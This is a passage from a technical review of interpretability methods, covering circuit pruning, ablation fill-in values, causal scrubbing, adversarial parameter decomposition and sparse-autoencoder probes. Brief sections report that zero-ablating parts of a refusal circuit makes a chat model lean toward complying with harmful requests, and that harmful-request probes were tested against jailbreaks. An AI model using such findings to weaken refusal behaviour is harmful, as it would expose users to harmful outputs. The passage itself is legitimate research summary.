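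Circuits could also leave out a step that the model relies on. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. A circuit for the pronoun task had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so averaging over all tokens still passed on the name's gender. According to Drori, the full model could not have used this shortcut.

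Some nodes' activations tracked different things once the rest of the network was pruned. In a circuit for the second task, one node was negative on female names, but in the full model it is positive on male names. Another node's activation at the last token depended on the first person's gender in the pruned model, and the node adjusted the score of "him" accordingly, but in the full model its activation there does not depend on that person's name. A node in a question circuit separated questions from statements only after pruning. Anyone who labels nodes by their activations in the pruned model, as Drori did at first, would mislabel these three.

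Drori's last test used new prompts. In the second task, the prompts used for pruning always named one male and one female character, so a model could get the right answer by using either the first character's gender or the opposite of the second character's. If both characters are male, the second rule wrongly gives "her". The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it must mostly use the first character's gender.

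Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. They did well on the prompts used for pruning, but they implemented the rule that the model does not use.

### Amplification by layer normalization

Part of the problem comes from layer normalization, which divides an activation by a measure of its overall size before the next layer uses it. Suppose the final activation has size 50 and a component of 5 along the direction that favors the right answer. After normalization, that component is 0.1. If pruning removes most of the nodes, the component might fall to 1 and the overall size to 10. The normalized component is still 0.1, so it has the same effect as before, even though the original signal has shrunk to a fifth of its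 size.

To prevent this, Drori recorded the divisors in the full model and used the same ones in the pruned model. In the example, this would reduce the component to 1/50, or 0.02. Circuits became much larger at the same task loss. Fixing the divisors removes one shortcut but doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. On same-gender prompts, the new circuits did better in the model with 3,072 residual dimensions but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori had tuned the pruning only once for each model and suspects that luck in the settings may explain the difference.

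*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) accounts for this amplification when comparing image classifiers before and after weight pruning. Zhang's version lets the divisor grow but never fall below its value in the full model. It also trains the masks to reproduce the model's decisions, because training on the correct labels would reward masks for fixing the model's mistakes.

With these precautions, circuits in the dense model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and those in the pruned models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. Without the limit on the divisor, the pruned models' circuits appeared smaller, so such comparisons need to control for normalization. This result does not contradict the 16-fold difference, because Zhang removed weights after ordinary training, whereas Gao and colleagues trained sparse models from the start. Gao and colleagues use a similar normalization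 step in their models. They also rescale each circuit's output after pruning, which they say may not be justified in general.

### How far the criticism goes

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses that question by examining single weights, including those in Gao and colleagues' coding model and in Drori's models, and its results are encouraging.

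Drori's replication replaced discarded activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used means. Drori chose zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits, though a commenter on his post reported generally finding the opposite. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though it needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. His results show how mask training can fail with zeros in two-layer models, but it remains unclear how many of Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same faults. Their bracket circuit has better support than most because it predicted an error in the unpruned model.

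Drori also looked for a score that would detect unfaithful circuits. One candidate was the share of the 20 most important nodes that a circuit includes, where a node's importance is how much task loss increases when only that node is ablated. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes had dense activations with no apparent meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes mainly keep other activations within their normal range. If so, a circuit could omit them and still describe the mechanism correctly.

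### Scores that depend on the fill-in value

The dependence on fill-in values was well known before this replication. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-examined several published circuits. The original circuit for the task with Mary and John reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name when its discoverers mean-ablated the attention heads outside it. But they had specified the circuit as a set of connections between heads. Ablating the connections outside it instead gave almost 150%, so the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

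Another circuit, for naming the sport an athlete plays, worked with mean ablation but scored zero with resample ablation, which pushes the model toward a different athlete's sport.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. If zeros replace the activations outside the circuit, a circuit for the task with Mary and John must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Averages over similar sentences already supply that, so the circuit can leave it out. On this view, the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on how the rest of the model is ablated.

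*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for the same circuits. Its software, CircuitKIT, gives a circuit a score of 1 if it matches the full model on the normal prompts and 0 if it matches the model on the corrupted ones. The selection methods in the table are gradient-based scores and contextual decomposition, which tracks the relevant part of each activation through the network.

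| Model and task | Method | Score with corrupted-prompt activations | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Gradient-based (EAP-GP) | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Mary and John | Gradient-based (EAP-IG) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2, Mary and John | Gradient-based (EAP-IG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, refusal | Gradient-based (EAP-IG) | 0.85 | −2.61 |

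For GPT-2 small, changing the fill-in value reverses which method looks better. For Gemma and Phi-2, the methods' scores are nearly equal when the fill-in values are corrupted-prompt activations but far apart when they are zeros.

The refusal circuit is the most extreme case. Seth and colleagues looked for the components that make a chat model refuse harmful requests, using harmless requests as the corrupted prompts. The circuit contains 256 of the model's 364 nodes. When the other 108 are set to their activations on harmless requests, the circuit keeps 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When those 108 are set to zero instead, the tendency to refuse a harmful request falls below the level for harmless ones by 2.61 times the original difference, so the reduced model leans toward complying.

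These results are compatible if the circuit needs information that the 108 nodes carry on both kinds of request, because only setting those nodes to zero removes it. The 85% then means that the circuit contains most of what distinguishes the two kinds of request, not that it can refuse by itself. This matters to anyone who plans to remove the other nodes. The experiment covers one model with one random seed, so the exact size of the reversal may differ for other models or seeds.

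Haider and colleagues also prefer to train masks with activations from corrupted prompts. They argue that replacing activations with zeros or means creates unusual conditions, in which pruning may learn a new solution instead of finding the existing one. Corrupted activations also push the output away from the right answer, and because a circuit has to overcome this, accidental solutions are harder to find. However, anything the two prompts have in common stays in place, which is the gap Gao and colleagues pointed out.

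### Many circuits or one mechanism

If training can arrive at many different sets of deletions, separate runs should find different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for such circuits. They found a first circuit with DiscoGP, then trained another mask with an extra penalty for each edge it reused. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each produced the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

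Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit across 20 runs with the penalty. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism and that the model contains many working alternatives. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, different circuits with the same output must exist. The proof relies on the number of possible subsets growing so fast with network size that some must add up to nearly the same result.

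This explanation closely resembles the cancellation problem. By this argument, many subsets must produce the right output in isolation, whether or not the model uses each of them as a separate mechanism. Some evidence also points to a common core. The 11 shared edges alone gave the right name on over 90% of prompts. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, gave it on 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about chance. In a separate experiment, they banned the three edges from the search, which then found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

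They reply that the three edges are not essential either. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. They also split the prompts by name order, searched for a circuit for each order, and found sparse circuits that worked without the three edges. This is good evidence against a single indispensable path, but handling only one name order is an easier task.

The number of alternatives also depends on how closely a circuit has to match the model. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starts with its usual KL divergence, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.34. With a loss based only on the right answer, the lowest value was 0.064. An explanation of the model should reproduce its whole output, so the KL divergence is the better criterion, and it rules out many of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues instead see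 the higher figure as a sign that matching the full output only makes the method appear stable.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar observations, although the two papers share an author. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later, after A B C, has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a search that removes edges one at a time when this barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

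The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this apparent specialization did not matter when the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands. Edges found in only one band's circuits also improved performance on other bands. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also had little effect.

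To check that their tests would have found a difference if one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue the model copies from the prompt, and under another it ignores the prompt and gives a memorized answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss advantages below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, as well as specialization within a component or at particular token positions.

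They also found that the unit of evaluation can hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each node in a circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The measured accuracy then includes the effect of many connections that the circuit's diagram leaves out.

The copying results show how circuits behave on other inputs, so they are stronger evidence about mechanisms than the low overlap between Chen and colleagues' circuits. They suggest that searches choose somewhat arbitrarily among redundant edges around a shared core. But this may not hold for every task or search method, and different circuits sometimes follow different rules. Drori's 77 circuits all did well on mixed pairs of names, and only the same-gender prompts revealed which ones followed the wrong rule.

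## Tests that put the removed parts back

Testing on new prompts exposed many of Drori's unfaithful circuits, but it only works if a researcher thinks of the right prompts. A researcher can also keep the original prompt, put some of the removed parts back and see whether the output changes. If the removed parts are irrelevant, the output should be the same whether all, some or none of them are present.

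### Every combination of removed parts

A standard circuit evaluation removes everything outside the circuit at once. If there are n parts outside, this tests only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of present and absent parts. If parts can also be present at partial strength, the number of combinations is infinite. The stricter standard requires the output to be the same for every combination. It catches the cancellation described earlier, in which a circuit keeps a contribution of +2 and drops +3 and −3 together.

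*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives a further reason for the standard. Suppose one set of parts explains how a model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns. A network with both sets includes some parts that were left out of the explanation for each task. If the network fails at either task, the two explanations can't be combined into a larger account of the model.

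### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes an earlier, similar test. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a diagram that shows which parts of the network matter, what each one represents and how they connect. The procedure then replaces as many activations as the hypothesis permits. A part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receives its activation from a random input. A part that is supposed to represent some property receives its activation from a random input that has the same value of that property.

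Suppose we hypothesize that one component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) meet this condition, so the component's activation on the second input should work equally well on the first. The procedure repeats this swap at every step back toward the input, and a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

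The method uses resample ablation because it tests whether a part carries relevant information about the current input, not whether the network would work without that part.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Scores are scaled so that 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Adding an account of how two of the heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses gave a score of 88%. Adding an account of how the third head checks the nesting instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. A more specific hypothesis scores lower because it permits more replacements, so more of its claims have to be right.

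The second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B the next time it sees A. In a two-layer model, the usual simple account of induction recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding more routes for information, such as letting a head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

However, causal scrubbing does not test every combination of activations. When several parts treated as irrelevant feed into the same node, it takes all their activations from the same random input. If two of these parts contribute +3 and −3 on one input and +5 and −5 on another, their contributions still cancel, so the test would not reveal that either affects the output.

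The method can also accept a hypothesis that omits something important. A model may use a rule of thumb and have other parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule applies, those parts only worsen performance. A hypothesis that ignores them can therefore score too well on those inputs, and the inflated score may hide other omissions. Redwood Research suggested adding an adversary that makes the hypothesis more specific in whichever way changes the result most.

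One author later wrote that the score was still the most reasonable measure of how much of a behavior an explanation accounts for, but had come to think that very faithful explanations were out of reach for any model larger than a toy. The team gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing, partly because of these results. A commenter replied that some explanations of tiny models, such as those trained on modular arithmetic, had done quite well on the test.

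### Dividing the weights into parts

Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis to test, while parameter decomposition searches for parts that meet the stricter standard. It divides the network's weights rather than its activations. Removing a part means subtracting it from the weights, so researchers don't have to choose a separate fill-in value, although removing the part completely sets its contribution to zero.

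The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tested on three toy networks. It writes the full list of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

For each input, APD uses a gradient to estimate each component's effect on the output, keeps the k components with the largest estimates and runs the network on their sum. Training aims to make all the components add up to the original weights, make the k kept components reproduce the original output, and keep each component simple, meaning that its matrices read from and write to few directions.

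APD found the known mechanisms in all three networks, but its selection rule has the same weaknesses as other attribution thresholds. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the gradient estimates can be wrong. The method also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and each component used as much memory as the whole network.

Braun and colleagues also explain why it is not enough for the kept components to reproduce the output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2. One could write this weight as 2 + 2 − 2, use the first part to explain the network's behavior on questions and the second to explain its behavior on statements, and treat the −2 as always inactive. The parts add up to the true weight, and one part is always enough to give the right output, but the network actually uses the same mechanism for both kinds of input. Putting the removed parts back reveals the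 mistake, because on a question, restoring the second part doubles the output and restoring only the −2 reduces it to zero.

In parameter decomposition, components count as inactive only if removing any amount of them, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Checking every combination would have taken too much compute, so APD used gradients instead.

### Causal importance and random masks

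Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients and the fixed k with random removals. Their method, SPD, divides each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

A subcomponent reads an activation along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. Subcomponents need far less memory than APD's components.

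Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that all of it has to stay. A small network predicts g from how strongly the subcomponent responds to the input. The mask m, the fraction of the subcomponent left in, is then

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore fall anywhere from g to 1. If g is 0.3 and r is 0.5, for example, m is 0.65. In the mask methods described earlier, the trained number ends up as the mask itself, whereas here it only sets a lower limit.

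SPD's training loss penalizes differences between the masked network's output and the original's, differences between the sum of the subcomponents and W, and the total causal importance. The last penalty pushes each subcomponent's causal importance g toward 0, and the first pushes it up when randomly removing that subcomponent changes the output.

In the cancellation example, suppose the parts that contribute +3 and −3 both have a causal importance of 0. Their masks are then r₁ and r₂, and the score is 2 + 3r₁ − 3r₂. This equals 2 only when the two masks are equal, and the average squared error is 1.5. To reduce the error, SPD has to raise the importance of both parts, whereas an ordinary learned mask could drop them.

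SPD found the correct mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones on which APD had struggled.

### Adversarial masks

Random masks mainly test the average case. In the cancellation example, the worst mask restores all of the +3 and none of the −3, which gives a squared error of 9, six times the average. The gap can be much larger with many parts, because errors from random masks partly cancel, but a mask can be chosen to make them add up. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random masks alone, they could find permitted masks that made its output worse than random guessing.

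Their newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary, a second optimizer that adjusts the r values to do as much damage as possible. It takes three steps for every training step and carries its choices over from one batch of text to the next. The training loss has five terms:

- the KL divergence from the original output under adversarial masks
- the same divergence under random masks
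- the total causal importance
- an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important on many tokens
- the size of whatever the subcomponents leave out of the weights

The extra penalty discourages using one subcomponent for several unrelated functions. If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch, the penalty is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). This expression is 666 for one subcomponent needed on 100 tokens, but totals only 567 for two subcomponents needed on 50 tokens each. The ordinary importance penalty would be the same in both cases.

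VPD also treats the difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents as a separate part, with its importance fixed at 0. The adversary can include any amount of it, so training tests whether this remainder matters, which most of the methods described so far never do.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them. To predict each subcomponent's importance, they trained another transformer, whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has. Nobody has explained how this larger network makes its predictions, so researchers have to use the masks to check them.

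Training with varied masks also made VPD less sensitive than transcoders to changes in the inputs. The researchers replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and trained these to preserve the model's output. In one arrangement, each transcoder received inputs that already contained the errors of earlier ones. The best transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 0.32, but by 1.6–2.2 when given the original model's activations as inputs. The more accurate inputs made them worse because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 in every arrangement. The best transcoders did better than VPD when the test matched their training, raising the loss by as little as 0.18.

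### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are important on even a short prompt, but many of them are used for other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore learned new importances for this one prompt, to keep only the subcomponents the model needs to predict "her" at that point.

They did this in three ways. The first, plain masking, uses the importances themselves as masks, much as in earlier circuit searches. The second uses random masks, and the third uses both random and adversarial masks, with four adversarial steps. The table shows the probability of "her" for each resulting set of subcomponents.

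| Masks used to find the parts | Parts kept | Plain masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns that could follow it. Removing the subcomponent at the end of the first path changes the full model's top prediction to "his", so this path matters in the full model too.

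With only these six parts, the model gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts promote "her" but do not suppress other paths that lead to different words. If the adversary restores the right removed parts, those paths dominate the output and the probability of "her" falls almost to zero.

This does not show that the model relies on every removed part in normal use, because the adversary can restore hundreds of parts in whatever proportions most damage this one prediction. The comparison also favors the 150-part graph, which was the only one trained against an adversary and faced the same number of adversarial steps in the test. A stronger adversary would probably lower its 0.443.

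The larger graph is also an inexact account of the model. Under plain masks it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with the model's 0.586, because it was trained to give "her" a high probability rather than to match the model's full output. The researchers say it still omits some of the relevant computation.

The researchers repeated the analysis on "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial training kept 160 parts, which gave "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial masks. These included 95 of the 150 parts from the princess graph, at the same token positions, but not the path that carries the female attribute. Plain masking again kept six parts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six parts, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns unless something in the text contradicts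 them.

### Closing a bracket

The other main example is the prompt "< u , v >", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Plain masking kept 14 parts, while adversarial training kept 158. The 14 parts predicted the bracket under plain masks but failed completely under adversarial ones.

This example provides better evidence against plain masking, because the researchers also removed parts from the full model. They looked at the subcomponents in the larger graph that write the output of layer 1's attention (counting from 0) at the position of "v". Removing these from three different versions of the network gave the following results:

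| Network from which they removed the parts | Probability of the closing bracket afterwards |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| 158-part graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| 158-part graph, plain masks | about 1.000 |

These parts look unnecessary when tested with plain masks, yet the full model fails without them. An ordinary ablation causes this failure, so it cannot be attributed to an unreasonably strong adversary.

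Removing the corresponding outputs in layer 2 lowered the probability to 0.02 and raised the probability of a round closing bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. Without them, the model still predicts a bracket, but often the wrong kind. Layer 3's attention matters much less, since removing two of its three output parts lowered the probability only to 0.498.

Removing the third of these destroyed the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this part mainly keeps later activations at their usual size. Drori suspected the same of many important nodes that were missing from his circuits. A graph that withstands an adversary has to include such parts, so not all of its 158 parts are steps in working out which bracket to close.

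### The case for the small graphs

The six parts in the princess graph are enough to produce the answer, and they also work on a slightly different prompt. On "The lady lost her crown", the same parts at the same positions give "her" a probability of 0.895 under plain masks, but 0.275 under random ones. The six parts also almost exactly match the strongest parts of the two main paths in the 150-part graph.

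The small bracket graph also contains important parts. Removing its two subcomponents that contribute most directly to the answer lowers the full model's probability from 0.547 to 0.046. Small graphs like this usefully summarize the main paths and are short enough to read, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 parts of the larger princess graph.

Some of what a small graph leaves out still matters to the model. Deleting the layer 1 attention outside the graph would break the model's bracket closing. This problem can't be detected from the small graphs' scores, because they are higher than the full model's under both plain and random masks.

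VPD's importances mostly end up near 0 or 1, so most parts are either kept or removed entirely. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest instead training a function to predict the level of detail at which each part becomes necessary. The same decomposition could then provide a six-part summary, a more accurate account with 150 parts, or anything in between.

They also believe the problem affects a large share of earlier work, because most circuit searches use masks without an adversary. Drori's results on weight-sparse models also suggest this. But the direct evidence from VPD comes from a few short prompts and one small model, and it does not show how badly any particular published circuit would fail.

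### How well VPD meets its own standard

VPD's own decomposition fails against a stronger adversary. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model as the adversary takes more steps.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's tokens would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher, even though the adversary changes only parts that VPD treats as at least partly removable. The adversary also had to keep each subcomponent's r value the same across 128 passages, so these failures are not specific to one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness but think a much better result is possible.

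The decomposition also loses a good deal of performance under milder tests. The researchers report this drop as the fraction of the model's training needed to reach the decomposition's loss, a measure similar to the compute-equivalent loss described earlier for GPT-4.

| Subcomponents left in | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, fully present | 2.72 | 82.4% |
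| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The second row leaves out only the remainder, the part of the weights that no subcomponent covers. VPD treats this remainder as irrelevant on every input, but without it the model performs as it did after 82.4% of its training. The loss rises by only 0.01, which corresponds to that much lost training mostly because the model was improving slowly by then.

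Bushnaq and colleagues consider these results good compared with the 10% for GPT-4, which came from replacing a single layer, whereas VPD replaces weights throughout the model. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency. They also argue that training directly on plain masks would make the low figure in the last row almost perfect, but would not mean that the decomposition captured more of the computation.

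The stricter standard does not lead to a single answer either. When the researchers repeated VPD from different random starts, the directions that subcomponents write to had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with their closest match in another run, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. The training may not yet have found the right parts, or a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, a possibility the researchers take seriously.

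### How much robustness to demand

Requiring the same output under every possible mask would be too strict if models use superposition, because inactive mechanisms would then add small amounts of interference that normally cancel out. Suppose 1,000 inactive mechanisms each change a score by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward. Their total effect is zero, and random masks typically shift the score by about 0.09. An adversary that keeps every upward change and removes every downward one shifts it by 5. To pass a test against such an adversary, an explanation would have to include mechanisms that the model is not really using.

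Removing all of the interference in the example has no effect, and only removing a selection tuned to the particular input changes anything. The weak latents in the study of introspection were different, since resetting hundreds of thousands of them together greatly reduced the behavior.

In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the adversary to one choice for a whole batch of text. A mechanism that raises a score slightly on one passage may lower it on another, so no single choice can exploit the interference on all of them. The adversary can still expose an error in the decomposition that affects many passages in the same way.

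This restriction is impossible when there is only one prompt. For the princess and bracket graphs, the adversary instead controlled only the subcomponents that already had some importance on that prompt, and all the others got random masks. The adversary still controlled hundreds of parts, so some of the 150 parts in the princess graph may be there only because it could exploit interference among them. The graph may therefore contain more parts than are needed to account for the model's behavior, although six are too few.

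The researchers do not settle how robust a decomposition should be, but they suggest basing this on which parts someone might realistically remove, and on which texts. For example, a developer might delete the subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology. The deleted set is very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text, so failures that require such a match would rarely matter. But if the decomposition had wrongly divided a mechanism the model uses everywhere, the same deletion could cause errors on many other subjects.

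In one such practical change, the researchers altered what a single subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other predictions. A conventional fine-tuning method given 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, it did less damage to nearby text than the manual edit but more across the whole dataset. The researchers chose this case because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so it is little evidence about harder edits. But it shows that a decomposition can be reliable enough for a particular use even though a strong adversary can break it.

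## Tests for computation in the unexplained remainder

People who say an unexplained remainder matters may mean that it contains information, that the model uses it, or that the model computes something with it. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for another. An adversary can show that removed parts are able to change a model's output, but not what those parts do in normal use.

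Suppose a model answers questions about the number of days in a month. Its SAE has a latent for February but none for leap years, so only the reconstruction error distinguishes 2024 from 2023. If a classifier can tell leap years from other years using the error alone, the error contains that information. The model uses the information if replacing the error on a 2024 prompt with the error from a 2023 prompt changes its answer for February from 29 to 28. If the same replacement does not change its answer for March, the model combines the year with the month, and the latents do not account for that step.

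| Claim about the remainder | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It contains information | Train the same classifier with and without the remainder | Whether the model uses the information |
| The model uses it | Remove it or swap it between prompts, and measure the output | What the model does with it |
| The model computes something with it | Propose a specific computation and predict the results of new interventions | Whether the account holds for other inputs |

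Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature more finely, into six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it. The highest level requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

### Probes on activations and reconstructions

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction cannot contain information that the activation lacks. If the same kind of probe does clearly worse on reconstructions than on the original activations, the SAE has probably lost information that the probe could use.

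The result of training a probe on the error alone is easy to misread, although this test seems more direct. If the error came only from uniform shrinkage, a probe could do as well on it as on the whole activation, even though the reconstruction had lost no information. A low score from a linear probe also does not show that a feature is absent, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a nonlinear readout may still recover it.

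*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations. It used 113 datasets of yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and each probe was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The SAE probes beat those on raw activations for only 2.2% of the datasets. They also gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

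Part of this gap comes from limiting the SAE probes to a few latents, rather than from information the SAE lost. These probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, whereas the other probes could use the whole activation. The SAE probes scored higher with more latents. They also scored higher when the SAE had a higher L0, as one would expect if its gate were discarding useful activity.

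A probe on a few latents can miss a concept. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it is not active on the French phrase. Probes on raw activations generally performed better under such changes.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a comparison that avoids the selection problem. They trained linear probes to detect harmful user requests, some on complete SAE reconstructions and others on raw activations. The training set included several jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A second test set drew requests from different sources and included new jailbreaks.

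On familiar data, the AUC was 0.0018 lower for reconstructions than for raw activations. On the new data it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat conversations. The probe on raw activations scored above 0.999 on the new data, which means it ranked fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of examples wrongly. The probe on reconstructions ranked roughly one in 20 wrongly.

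Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. Given the small gap on familiar data, it is also possible that the reconstructions still contain what is needed for the new prompts, but the probe learned a direction that works only on the old ones. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. A score close to 1 would mean that the information survived reconstruction.

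Smith and colleagues also tried probes on a few latents, but these probes did worse on the new data than probes on whole activations. Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that this does not test whether an SAE's decomposition is complete. Even a perfect SAE might not do better on this test, because the property of interest may depend on more than a few of the model's concepts. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, made a similar point about their study. The commenter added that using one layer for every task puts sparse probes at a disadvantage, since the model may represent a property clearly only in some other layer.

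One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that a large gap still suggests that the SAE hasn't found the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. Marks's objections are convincing for probes on a few latents, but they don't apply to the comparison with complete reconstructions, because a perfect SAE would reproduce the activation exactly and leave no gap.

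### Changing one detail of the text

Probes need many labeled examples. To check a single distinction, a researcher can instead change one detail of a sentence and see where the change appears. Because an activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, any change in it splits exactly:

change in activation = change in reconstruction + change in error

If replacing "3 doses" with "8 doses" in a sentence changes the activation but barely changes the reconstruction, the reconstruction error contains nearly all of the difference between the two activations.

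Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the latents respond to such edits. If z is the list of latent activations before the edit and z′ the list after it, the response is

D = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

The main experiments used 50 sentence pairs for each of six kinds of edit: semantic substitutions, typos, negations, synonyms, changed numbers and changed word order. Balogh measured the average of the weakest fifth of responses. He also measured how unequal the responses were, using the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all the responses are equal. Responses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 have a coefficient of 0.45. Doubling all four leaves the coefficient unchanged, so a low coefficient can also mean that the latents respond weakly to everything.

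Three common training objectives, including an L1 penalty and JumpReLU, gave similarly uneven responses. Balogh then added the Gini coefficient to the training loss. This raised the average of the weakest fifth by 0.056 in GPT-2 small and by about 0.13 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, but changed the normalized reconstruction error on general text by less than 0.001. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations equally well but differ in which changes to the text their latents reveal.

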